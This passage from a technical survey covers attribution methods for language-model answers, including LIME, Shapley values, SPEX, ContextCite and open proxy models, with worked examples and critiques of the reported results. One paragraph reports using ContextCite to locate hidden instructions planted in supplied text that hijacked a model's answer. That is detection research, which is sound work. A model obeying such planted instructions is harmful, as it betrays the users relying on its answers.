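Some questions require replacing part of the prompt instead of deleting it. In one of Rauba and colleagues' examples, the answers to a request for legal advice are sensitive to the person's name. An auditor would want to know whether the name makes a difference, and swapping it for another name tests this, whereas deleting it would show how the model handles an anonymous client. Likewise, deleting "invoice 45 days overdue" measures the effect of not mentioning the invoice, while replacing it with "invoice paid" measures the effect of a contradictory record. Each choice defines a different v, with its own Shapley values that satisfy every axiom.

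For this reason, I think an attribution score means little unless it is reported with whatever replaced the removed text. Where possible, the perturbed prompt should be one the service could plausibly receive, which favours removing whole sentences or records over single words.

### The choice of unit

In the upgrade example, suppose the company treats A and B as a single unit, "payment history". Its leave-one-out score is 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, whereas A and B each scored 0 when removed separately. C stays at 0.30. The Shapley values become 0.65 for the payment history and 0.25 for the rule. The model and its answers have not changed, but leave-one-out now ranks the payment history first instead of last.

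Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets users choose how to divide the prompt into units. It removes units in many combinations, asks the model for ten responses each time, and records the share that meet a condition, such as containing "no". In their worked example, GPT-4o mini advises against recommending a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer won't eat raw meat. With sentences as units, the two sentences containing these facts scored highest, but they also contained other material. The user then made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate units, and these scored highly. The explanation's fidelity, which CafGa measures by removing and restoring units in order of score, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

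Part of that rise comes from how CafGa draws its curves, which plot the change in the answer against the percentage of words removed. Isolating the few decisive words produces the same change with fewer words removed. This makes the explanation more precise, but a user who keeps redrawing units until the expected phrases are highlighted may still be confirming a guess. Boyle and colleagues included the fidelity measure partly to guard against this.

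In the CafGa user study, ten people made explanations with the tool, and four others with machine-learning experience compared these with automatic ones. The four judges chose the human-made explanation as most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. Four judges are very few, and their sense of what is helpful measures plausibility more than faithfulness. In a study with 88 participants, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and ones that went down to phrases.

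### Units that work together

An *interaction* score can show that A and B duplicate each other, which one number per unit cannot. With C absent, A and B each raise the score by 0.60, but together they raise it by the same amount. Their joint effect is 0.60 less than the sum of their separate effects, so the two units are redundant. A and C show a slight *synergy* because they add 0.60 and 0.20 separately but 0.90 together, which is 0.10 more than the sum.

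*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which looks wrong because both words are negative. The praise comes from the two words together, so masking "never" alone turns the sentence into a complaint.

The difficulty is the number of candidates. A hundred units form 4,950 pairs, and about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few of these usually matter. It writes the score as a sum with one term for each possible group T of units:

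v(S) = Σ (−1)^(number of units in both S and T) × F(T)

F(T) is large if the score depends on the units in T jointly, and most F(T) are close to zero. SPEX chooses its masks so that each measurement combines many of these terms, usually with at most one large term. Shifting the masks flips the large term's sign in a pattern that identifies its units. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, the technique used to recover messages from noisy radio signals.

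Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini with an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people. The model had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever", and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction is consistent with that explanation, but it cannot show how the model came to make this error.

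For 100 units, SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of units, so 1,000 units need only about 50% more calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of calls roughly tenfold. It relies on the fact that when a group of units has a large joint effect, the smaller groups inside it usually have large effects too. In the paper's tests, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one unit from an important group were also important. ProxySPEX therefore masks units at random, fits gradient-boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) to the scores, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It predicted the model's output for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a linear model without interactions.

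ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX, but that is still around 2,000 to explain one answer. Butler and colleagues tested it on small open models with graded scores, and a hosted model that returns only varying text would need more calls. ProxySPEX also does worse when a large joint effect has no smaller effects beneath it. For example, when two negations cancel out, removing either one reverses the answer and removing both restores it. The output is also harder to read, because matching the trees' accuracy took around 200 terms, far more than a shop manager or a customer could be expected to check.

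## Local surrogates: a simple model fitted around one prompt

ProxySPEX needed around 200 terms to describe how one answer depended on its prompt. A *local surrogate* is usually far simpler: a formula with one coefficient per unit that imitates the target model's behaviour on versions of a single prompt. For the support assistant that refused the upgrade, it would be

predicted score = b + w_A·z_A + w_B·z_B + w_C·z_C

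where z_A is 1 if the prompt contains unit A and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for B and C. The coefficients w serve as the attribution scores, and the intercept b is the predicted score when all three units are missing.

### How LIME works

The best-known way to fit such a formula is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed for classifiers. It has five steps:

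1. Sample versions of the input. For each one, pick at random how many units to keep, then which ones.
2. Send each version to the target model and score the output, using a scalarizer if it is text.
3. Give each version the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as versions get less similar.
4. Choose at most K units with the *lasso*, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. Then find the coefficients for those K units that minimise the sum of weight × (actual score − predicted score)².
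5. Read off the coefficients. A positive one means that the unit pushed the score up.

Unlike leave-one-out, LIME removes several units at once, so each coefficient reflects what a unit adds on average, including when others are missing. To test whether this matters, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained simple sentiment classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should name. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. LIME used 15,000 samples per explanation in these tests, which takes little compute with a small classifier on a laptop but is expensive with a hosted model that charges for every call.

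Removing many units at once also makes better use of noisy replies. In the earlier example with 20 units, leave-one-out needed 480 calls. If each version drops every unit with probability one half, every call helps estimate all 20 coefficients, and roughly 85 calls give the same precision. That holds only if the units' effects are additive, because any departure from additivity acts as further noise.

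*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME draws its versions of the prompt at random, so the coefficients have an uncertainty that users should not ignore. A quick check is to refit the formula on random halves of the saved replies. If the top unit changes between halves, the explanation isn't ready to share.

### The neighbourhood decides the explanation

The upgrade example has only eight versions, so sampling is unnecessary. An unweighted fit to all eight gives A and B 0.325 each and C 0.275, with an intercept of 0.225. The values for A, B and C match the averages from TokenSHAP's subtraction. The formula predicts 1.15 for the full prompt, whose true score is 1.00. Its *R-squared*, the share of the variation in scores that it reproduces, is 0.73.

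A fit to just the original and the three single removals gives 0, 0 and 0.30, the leave-one-out scores. LIME's weights place it somewhere between these two. Suppose that each missing unit cuts a version's weight to a quarter:

| Versions in the fit | A | B | C | R-squared | Prediction without A and B (true score 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equal weights | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
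| All eight, weight cut to a quarter per missing unit | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.296 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Original and single removals only | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same assistant, prompt and scores produce opposite rankings depending on a weighting setting that the assistant's behaviour does not determine. With this form of weighting, A and B rank above C if each missing unit reduces a version's weight by less than a quarter, and below C otherwise.

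R-squared isn't enough to make the choice either. The formula in the last row fits perfectly because it uses four numbers to match four scores, yet it predicts a firm refusal when both mentions of the unpaid bill are gone. A better test is to hold back some versions, including ones with the kind of change the reader cares about, and see how well the formula predicts them. Ribeiro and his co-authors suggested estimating the fit and showing it to users. A heat map, which colours each unit by its coefficient, doesn't show the fit or the neighbourhood.

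The right neighbourhood depends on the question, as does the choice between leave-one-out and Shapley values. A narrow neighbourhood suits questions about the effect of a single edit, but finding out which information the assistant used requires versions of the prompt that lack both A and B.

### Kernel SHAP: weights that produce Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights for which the same regression returns Shapley values. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the weight for a version that keeps k of d units as

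weight = (d − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose k units from d) × k × (d − k) ]

The denominator is zero for the full and empty prompts, so their weight is infinite and the formula must match both scores exactly. In the upgrade example, the other six versions each get a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 0.317, 0.317 and 0.267, which are the Shapley values from the previous section. This method, called Kernel SHAP, can also estimate Shapley values from a sample of the versions.

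These weights are highest for prompts that keep nearly all or almost none of their units, rather than falling with distance from the original. With 20 units, a prompt missing one unit and a prompt with only one left each get a weight of 0.05, almost 50,000 times the weight of a prompt with ten. If the assistant answers a nearly empty prompt with a question, that reply counts as much as its response to a nearly complete one.

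### C-LIME: fewer calls, closer to the original

C-LIME, the LIME variant in the MExGen framework, sets the number of versions in proportion to the number of units and limits how many units any version can lose. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mostly used ten versions per unit and removed at most three units at a time. A 20-unit prompt therefore takes 200 calls, compared with thousands for ordinary LIME and 159 for L-SHAP. They also replaced the distance-based weights, so that each group of versions missing the same number of units gets the same total weight.

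The units that C-LIME removes together need not be neighbours, so it can detect A and B even if they are thirty lines apart, but it rarely will. If the 200 versions include 20 single removals and the rest are split equally between pairs and triples, only about two versions will lack both A and B. A and B would then each score around 0.05, against roughly 0.30 for C. C-LIME therefore has much of the same difficulty with repeated information as leave-one-out.

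In the test that removed each method's top-ranked text and measured the fall in score, C-LIME beat leave-one-out by 0.3 to 3.4 points in all five pairings of model and dataset. It beat L-SHAP in three pairings, tied in one and lost in one, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues overstate slightly when they say it consistently outperforms the other methods. Participants in their user study judged C-LIME's explanations more faithful than L-SHAP's, but such judgments measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

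### ContextCite: a sparse fit to the answer's probability

ContextCite explains which sentences in a supplied text led a model to generate a particular statement. Unlike methods that focus on small changes to the prompt, it drops each sentence with probability one half and does not weight the resulting samples by their distance from the original. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the result a global surrogate because it covers every combination of sentences, but it is local in the sense used here because it concerns one prompt.

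The surrogate is fitted to the *logit* of p, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model would generate the original statement. A linear formula can predict impossible probabilities, such as the 1.15 from the fit above, but a logit can take any value. The conversion also stretches differences near 0 and 1. A rise in p from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 2.2 to the logit, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds another 2.4.

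Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depended on only a few sentences. The lasso takes advantage of this, so the number of versions it needs grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. In one example they fitted a surrogate for 98 sentences with 32 versions, where leave-one-out would have needed a call for each sentence. Across three datasets, ContextCite with 32 versions matched or beat leave-one-out, attention and the other baselines. The same 32 versions can also explain any other statement in the reply with little extra computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the method to individual tokens, with the same two design choices.

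Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on answers whose cause was known. They hid instructions in the supplied text that hijacked the model's answer, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, and in 90% and 85% of attacks in two sets of about 20 each on Phi-3-mini. In one miss, the planted instruction changed only a detail of the answer.

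Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear formula to fail when many sentences repeat the same information. If a fact appears twice, a quarter of the versions lack both copies, but if it appears five times, only one version in 32 lacks them all, and a sample of 32 may contain no such version. They therefore suggest holding back a few versions to test the fit. ContextCite can also miss indirect influence. If a reply says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second statement follows from the first, so removing the source sentence may barely affect the second statement's probability. The method predicted the effect of removals less well when the units were single words, possibly because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

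ContextCite does not work with text-only access, because the caller needs the probability of the original statement under each changed prompt. Estimating that probability by counting how often the statement reappears is impractical. If each token in a 40-token reply has a probability of 0.8, the exact text will come back about once in 7,500 calls, and far less often when a decisive sentence is missing from the prompt. A count of zero also has no finite logit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only open models, from the Llama 3, Phi-3 and Mistral families.

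A support team with text-only access could keep the random removals but fit the lasso to a different target, the share of replies that refuse the upgrade. It could measure that share by requesting 20 replies for each version of the prompt, which takes 640 calls for 32 versions. The ContextCite results don't show how well this would work.

### gSMILE: distances between prompts and between answers

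Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, describe a LIME variant that needs only text. It removes or replaces words in the prompt, collects the new outputs and computes two distances:

- The distance between the original and changed prompts sets the weight, through the same kind of exponential formula as LIME's.
- The distance between the original and new outputs is the score that the linear formula tries to predict.

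Both use the *Wasserstein distance*. For two texts, this is the least total movement needed to turn one text's words into the other's, with each word represented as a point in an embedding space. Replacing "boots" with "shoes" takes much less movement than replacing it with "invoice". Because the score measures change, a word matters if the output moves further when that word is missing from the prompt.

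gSMILE estimates a p-value for each output change and excludes prompt versions whose change isn't significant. This step is questionable because those versions are the evidence that the missing words didn't matter, so excluding them could make unimportant words look influential.

Dehghani and colleagues tested the method on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1 70B. Only the first two are closed, and both date from 2023. Some of the heat maps are labelled GPT-4 or Claude 3.5, but those models don't appear in the numerical tests.

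To measure *accuracy*, the researchers labelled the important words in ten prompts and checked whether gSMILE ranked them above the rest. It scored 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and Llama and 0.88 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores measure agreement with human expectations, so a faithful explanation would score lower if the model ignored a word that people consider central.

To test *stability*, they added a token to the end of each prompt and compared the sets of important words before and after. They measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, so two three-word sets that share two words have an overlap of 0.5. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama and 0.44 for Claude, which means this trivial edit often changed which words the heat map highlighted.

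The paper also reports a correlation of 0.994 between the accuracy scores and the models' published benchmark results, and treats it as evidence of faithfulness. But the correlation is based on only three models, and a model's benchmark results have no bearing on whether a heat map reflects what influenced the model's output.

The *fidelity* results show how well the linear formula fitted the output changes. These are the R-squared values, weighted by closeness, for "What is the meaning of life?":

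| Versions of the prompt | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Dehghani and colleagues suggest that extra versions improve the local fit but dilute the overall pattern. A less flattering explanation is that 32 versions were too few. Six words can be kept or removed in only 64 ways, so the two largest runs must repeat some combinations and probably cover most of them. In those runs, R-squared was 0.15 to 0.45, so none of the linear formulas reproduced even half of the variation.

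Small samples inflate R-squared. An unweighted formula with six coefficients, fitted to 32 points of pure noise, would have an R-squared of about 0.19, and unequal weights would raise it. This can't explain the whole drop, because R-squared adjusted for sample size also falls, from 0.64 to 0.41 for GPT-3.5. The choice of distance measures may also have raised the score. Dehghani and colleagues tried five pairings on GPT-3.5 and adopted the one that scored 0.71. The other four scored between 0.32 and 0.53.

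### Prompts that produce or edit images

Little in this procedure depends on the output being text. The master's thesis *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies gSMILE to models that edit a picture according to a written instruction. The method keeps the picture the same, removes words from the instruction, and measures how much each edited image differs from the result of the original instruction. For "Transform the weather to make it snowing", only the versions containing "snowing" produced snowy scenes.

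The same approach would work for a model that generates images from text alone. As with text, the caller would need several outputs per prompt, or a fixed seed where the service accepts one. A distance between images measures only how much changed. An edit that fails to add snow and an edit that adds snow but repaints the house might be equally far from the original. To find out which words produced the snow, the caller could instead use a classifier or a human judge to record whether each image contains snow.

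If the input includes a picture, parts of the picture can be units too. LIME divides it into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 people. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Single patches can't represent a feature spread across the whole picture, such as a sepia tone that leads a model to call a photograph "retro".

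The evidence for image editing comes from open models. Dehghani's tests used Instruct-Pix2Pix and Img2Img-Turbo, which anyone can download and run with a fixed seed at no charge per image. A closed service may not let users fix the seed, and it may charge for each image.

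## Open proxy models in place of a closed one

Researchers can run an open language model on their own hardware, get the log-probability of any text, and obtain the same scores when they repeat a test. Hosted models offer little of this, so some researchers send the perturbed prompts to an open model, used as a *proxy*, and treat the result as an explanation of the hosted model. Unlike a local surrogate, a proxy is already trained, and it is not guaranteed to depend on the same parts of a prompt as the target.

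One reason to use an open proxy model is to save money. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who wants LIME explanations for 50 examples. At 1,000 perturbations per example, this takes 50,000 calls, which cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. The calls to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 for their own experiments cost about $20,000. They list prices of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o and $0.07 for Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model that also fits on a single consumer graphics card.

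The other motive is access to probabilities. Callers who receive only text cannot compute how probable the original answer remains after a change to the prompt. With an open model, they can compute this for any answer, including one that another model generated.

### Scoring the closed model's answer with an open one

RoPE-LIME, a method that Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, built on gSMILE, calls the closed model only once:

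1. Send the full prompt to the closed model and save its answer.
2. Mask different parts of the prompt. For each version, use the open model to compute how probable the saved answer is.
3. Fit a weighted linear formula to the changes in probability, as LIME does, but take the size of each coefficient, ignoring its sign, as the attribution score.

The weights depend on a faster, approximate variant of gSMILE's Wasserstein distance. It uses rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position as a rotation, so that masking one word changes the representation of the others less.

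Picov and Goru used GPT-4o mini as the closed model and Qwen-8B as the open one. They labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 quiz questions and measured how often a method ranked a labelled word above an unlabelled one, where 0.5 is chance. RoPE-LIME scored 0.56 and gSMILE, which sent every perturbation to GPT-4o mini, scored 0.43, both poor results. gSMILE's developers had reported far higher accuracy on their own prompts, so such scores evidently depend heavily on who chooses the questions and labels the words.

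In a second test, the units were sentences and the labels were the supporting facts from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. RoPE-LIME scored between 0.62 and 0.89, depending on the number of sentences, against 0.45 to 0.77 for leave-one-out. But Picov and Goru tried many sampling settings and reported the best one for each prompt length, measured on the same examples. For the longest prompts, with only 24 examples, the best setting scored 0.82 and the runner-up 0.68, so luck may account for part of the lead. The method also needs more perturbations than Picov and Goru claim. They describe the number as logarithmic in the number of units, but the best settings multiply that logarithm by the number of units or half of it.

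A larger problem is that the labels record what a person would expect to matter. Neither test removed the highlighted text from GPT-4o mini's prompt to see whether its answer changed. Suppose the support assistant refuses an upgrade because of an overdue invoice and replies, "We can't upgrade plans while a bill is unpaid." An open model may give that sentence a high probability mainly because it repeats the company's rule, and would then highlight the rule. That would correctly explain how the open model scores the reply, but it might not explain why the assistant refused. Step 3 also ignores the signs, so a line that made the refusal less likely can get the same colour as one that supported it.

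### Checking a proxy before relying on it

In a paper accepted at the language-technology conference ACL 2026, Liu and colleagues start from evidence that different language models often behave alike. They accept that a particular pair may differ, so their *screen-and-apply* framework tests the proxy before using it.

Both LIME and Kernel SHAP produce a linear formula. Liu and colleagues define its fidelity as the share of perturbed prompts on which it correctly predicts the target model's answer. Write q_proxy for the fidelity of a formula fitted to the proxy's replies, and q_direct for that of a formula fitted to the target's. For each example, the framework computes

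d = q_proxy − 0.9 × q_direct

If the direct formula predicts 90% of the target's answers and the proxy's formula predicts 85%, d is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04. The *task-level* test adds examples until a 99% confidence interval for the average d lies entirely above zero or entirely below it. The proxy passes if the interval is above zero and fails if it is below. It also fails if the interval still includes zero after 50 examples. Checking the interval after every example makes a false pass more likely than the 99% confidence level implies.

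The framework then applies the *instance-level* check to each new prompt. If the proxy and the target give the same answer to the unaltered prompt, the framework uses the proxy's explanation. If they differ, it computes an explanation directly from the target.

The experiments covered 12 models: seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, two of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The tasks were judging the sentiment of 2,210 sentences, answering 1,321 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and writing short answers to 200 factual questions. Liu and colleagues report that proxy explanations reached over 90% of the fidelity of direct ones and cut the cost by 88.2%.

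The 90% figure partly reflects the pass mark of 0.9. It is more informative that every expensive model had at least one cheap proxy that passed, and that, on average, 98.9% of the proxies the task-level test accepted met the standard over the full dataset. The test was stricter than necessary with LIME, rejecting about a fifth to a quarter of the proxies that were good enough.

The saving of 88.2% is for GPT-4o, the most expensive target. With LIME and proxies that charged for calls, the average saving on the multiple-choice questions was 71% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-4o mini. These savings are lower partly because every prompt on which the proxy and target disagree costs the full price. Screening also adds the kind of expense the method was meant to avoid, since testing 50 examples with 1,000 perturbations each takes 50,000 calls to the target. The framework therefore saves money for someone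 with hundreds or thousands of similar prompts, but a manager who wants to understand one refusal would do better to run the explanation directly on the target.

Formulas transferred much better on some tasks than on others. On sentiment, LIME formulas from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted 89% of GPT-4o's answers. On high-school chemistry, formulas from the larger Qwen 2.5 14B predicted only 65%, or 74% after excluding the questions on which the two models gave different answers. Formulas derived directly from nine of the other models predicted 86% to 90% of those models' own chemistry answers.

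Users can also act on proxy explanations. Liu and colleagues used them to shorten prompts and remove poisoned examples, and got results close to those of direct explanations.

### Matching answers and matching attributions

Chlenski and colleagues applied a stricter test by checking whether the two models' scores change in the same way when a sentence is removed from the prompt. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage and answers a question with "true" or "false". They removed each sentence in turn, including the question and the instructions, which gave 27,516 perturbations.

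Let ℓ(x) be a model's log-odds of "true" over "false" for prompt x, and let Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i), which is the leave-one-out score of sentence i. Then

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ of proxy, ℓ of target), over all prompts

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ of proxy, Δℓ of target), over all removed sentences

r is the Pearson correlation coefficient, and its square is the R-squared of a straight line that predicts one list of numbers from the other. r does not depend on the scale of either list, which is useful because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of Llama 3.1 8B stay below 10.

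| Median over pairs of models | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Open model with hosted model, removing sentences | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| All pairs, removing single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Open model with hosted model, removing single words | 0.672 | 0.130 |

The second and fourth rows matter most to someone choosing a proxy. The hosted group includes three large Llama models that the researchers accessed through an interface. Even the best open proxy for a hosted model had an attribution fidelity of 0.555. For single words, the typical proxy reproduced about an eighth of the variation in the target's scores, so a word-by-word heat map from an open model is weak evidence about a closed one.

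As a baseline for the agreement of 0.451, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among sentences that had the same role and position in prompts to which each model had given the same answer. The shuffled scores still agreed with the other model's at 0.175. Nearly all of that agreement came from the question, because removing it moves any model away from its answer. When they counted only sentences from the passage, agreement fell to 0.017 for the shuffled scores but only to 0.404 for the real ones, so the models share some dependence on what the passage says.

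A hosted model's scores vary between runs, which limits the attribution fidelity a proxy can reach. Over five repeat runs, that limit was 0.913 for the noisiest pair, GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, so random variation explains very little of the shortfall. It doesn't explain the drop for single words either, because open models showed the same drop when compared with one another, and their scores are identical on every run.

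Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite returned identical results in all five repeat runs, but its attribution scores correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier. A provider can alter a model without changing its name, so a proxy that passed a test may need to be retested later.

Proxies did worst at predicting the effect of the system prompt. In a separate experiment on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the instructions with ten alternatives. Average agreement on answers rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but agreement on how each answer had shifted was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company and agreed closely on the answers, had an agreement of 0.095 on the shifts. To find out how a new instruction will affect a hosted model, a deployer has to test it on that model.

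### Why similar attention does not give similar explanations

One model's attention predicts another's attribution scores very poorly, even though open models agree so well on attention that it seems natural to borrow it from a proxy. Averaged attention had a median agreement of 0.904 between open models. Even the smallest Qwen, whose answers resembled no other model's, attended to the same tokens as the larger Qwen models.

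Part of the explanation is that attention has no sign. A sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" may both receive high attention, but their attribution scores have opposite signs. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the signs of the attribution scores, averaged attention accounted for about 20% of the variation in those scores. Some of that came from the question, which receives the most attention and has the largest effect. Among passage sentences alone, the figure was 12% to 14%, depending on how they combined the attention values.

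The rest of the explanation is that log-odds read the final internal state along only one direction, v. If removing a sentence shifts that state by Δz, then

Δℓ = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them)

The same removal can shift two models' internal states by similar lengths but at different angles to v. Across open models, the lengths agreed at 0.843 and the cosines with v at only 0.201. The instructions inflate the agreement on length, because removing them changes every model's internal state a great deal but the answer very little. For passage sentences, the lengths agreed at 0.599. Attribution scores for these sentences agreed better (0.394) than the cosines did (0.137), so the angles alone don't determine how well the scores agree.

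The length of the shift predicts the size of another model's attribution scores better than attention does, accounting for 42.5% of the variation on passage sentences. But measuring it requires removing each sentence from the proxy's prompt, and the same runs also give the proxy's attribution scores, including their signs.

### Reconciling the two results

One paper finds that explanations obtained from cheap models have over 90% of the fidelity of those obtained directly from expensive ones. The other finds that proxies reproduce less than half of the variation in attribution scores. These findings can both be right because the papers select different cases and measure different things.

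Liu and colleagues keep only proxies that pass a test and prompts on which the two models give the same answer, while Chlenski and colleagues include every model pair and every question in their medians. This difference matters because prediction fidelity mostly measures whether two models agree on the answer. When models answer "true" or "false" confidently, their log-odds form two distant clusters, and a straight line through them fits well even if the models' confidence within each cluster is unrelated.

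When both models correctly answered "true", prediction fidelity fell to 0.214, while attribution fidelity was 0.559. When both correctly answered "false", the figures were 0.197 and 0.508. This reverses the overall gap between the two measures, so the overall gap doesn't show that models generally share answers more than they share the influences behind them. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a proxy, because the pairs of models that scored highest on it also tended to score highest on attribution fidelity.

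Even on those favourable questions, proxies left almost half of the variation unexplained. Here the choice of measure matters, because an answer can stay the same while the influences behind it differ. Suppose a hosted assistant and a proxy both refuse an upgrade, with log-odds of 4.0 and 3.5 in favour of refusing:

| Sentence removed | Fall in the hosted model's log-odds | Fall in the proxy's log-odds |
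|---|---|---|
| The invoice is 45 days overdue | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| No upgrades while a bill is unpaid | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| The customer has asked twice | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The customer joined in 2019 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Removing any single part of the input changes neither model's answer, so the proxy predicts the hosted model's answer every time, but its attribution fidelity is 0.04. A user who trusted the proxy would blame the company's rule for a refusal that depended mainly on the invoice.

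LIME removes many words at once, so more answers flip in Liu and colleagues' tests than in this example. But their sentiment results suggest that accuracy was too easy a measure. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, seems to have given the same answer to nearly every perturbed prompt, since a linear formula predicted its replies 98.8% of the time. The same formula matched GPT-4o mini on only 12.7% of prompts. Because there are two possible answers, always giving the opposite answer would match GPT-4o mini on about 87%.

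That rule would ignore the prompt, yet it would still beat the formulas from Llama 3.1 70B (70%), Llama 3.1 8B (80%) and Qwen 2.5 72B (85%). It would probably pass the task-level test too, because direct formulas for most of the other models scored 86% to 92%, which would put the pass mark at about 83% or lower. For GPT-4o the same rule would score 74%, so a real explanation would have more room to improve on it. Comparing every proxy with the best constant guess would show how much of the proxy's accuracy comes from the prompt.

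The weaker measure has one practical advantage in that it needs only the target's answers. Both of Chlenski and colleagues' measures need log-probabilities, so they can't be applied directly to hosted models that return only text. Even when a model returns some log-probabilities, the ones needed may be missing. When GPT-4.1 was almost certain of one answer, the other was often not among the 19 tokens the interface reported, and the researchers had to drop those cases.

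### When Qwen's explanation holds for GPT-4o

An average of about 0.4 hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues therefore examined individual BoolQ questions, using Qwen 2.5 14B as the proxy for GPT-4o, and looked for a way to predict when a user can trust the proxy.

The sign they found is *support*, which measures how strongly the proxy's answer depends on a single sentence of the passage. If Qwen answers "true" with log-odds of 6, and removing one sentence lowers them to 1, that sentence has a support of 5. The support for the whole prompt is the highest value of any sentence in the passage. The calculation uses only the proxy, so it requires no calls to the closed model.

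On the third of prompts with the highest support, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest. On the high-support prompts, a sentence picked at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, which requires no model, matched 63% of the time, so using Qwen added 19 points.

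The pattern held for all six hosted targets, with match rates of 76% to 86% on high-support prompts and 43% to 53% on the rest. As a proxy, Llama 3.1 8B did nearly as well as Qwen. Pairs of hosted models typically matched each other 78% of the time on Qwen's high-support prompts, so a closed proxy would have been no better than an open one.

Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict a higher match. The match was 57% on the one-third of prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the others (medians over the six targets). A model can be very confident in an answer that depends on several sentences, or on none in particular.

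High support also works mainly for "true" answers. The proxy answered "true" in more than four-fifths of the high-support prompts, usually because one sentence stated the fact. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and removing sentences can't reveal the effect of missing information. When the proxy answered "false", high support raised the match only to between 53% and 68%.

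The proxy is least helpful when the closed model makes a mistake, which is when people are most likely to want an explanation. When the closed model gave a wrong answer and Qwen a right one, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even on high-support prompts, compared with 66% to 80% when Qwen made the same mistake. This supports Liu and colleagues' rule of discarding a proxy's explanation whenever the two models disagree on the answer.

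All these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and from short or constrained answers. Chlenski and colleagues scored only the label that would begin the model's reply, and Liu and colleagues capped free-text answers at 20 tokens. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) covers conversational replies and biographical text, but its closed target is still GPT-4o mini. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers would be a harder target, because the proxy would have to respond to the prompt as the model does throughout the reasoning as well as in the answer.

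## Global surrogates: simple models of behaviour over many prompts

A local surrogate describes the target model's behaviour on one prompt, so a lender can't use it to learn how its screening assistant treats applicants in general. A *global surrogate* imitates the model over a whole class of prompts, such as all loan applications. Its inputs are features of each case, like income or missed payments, rather than the units of a single prompt.

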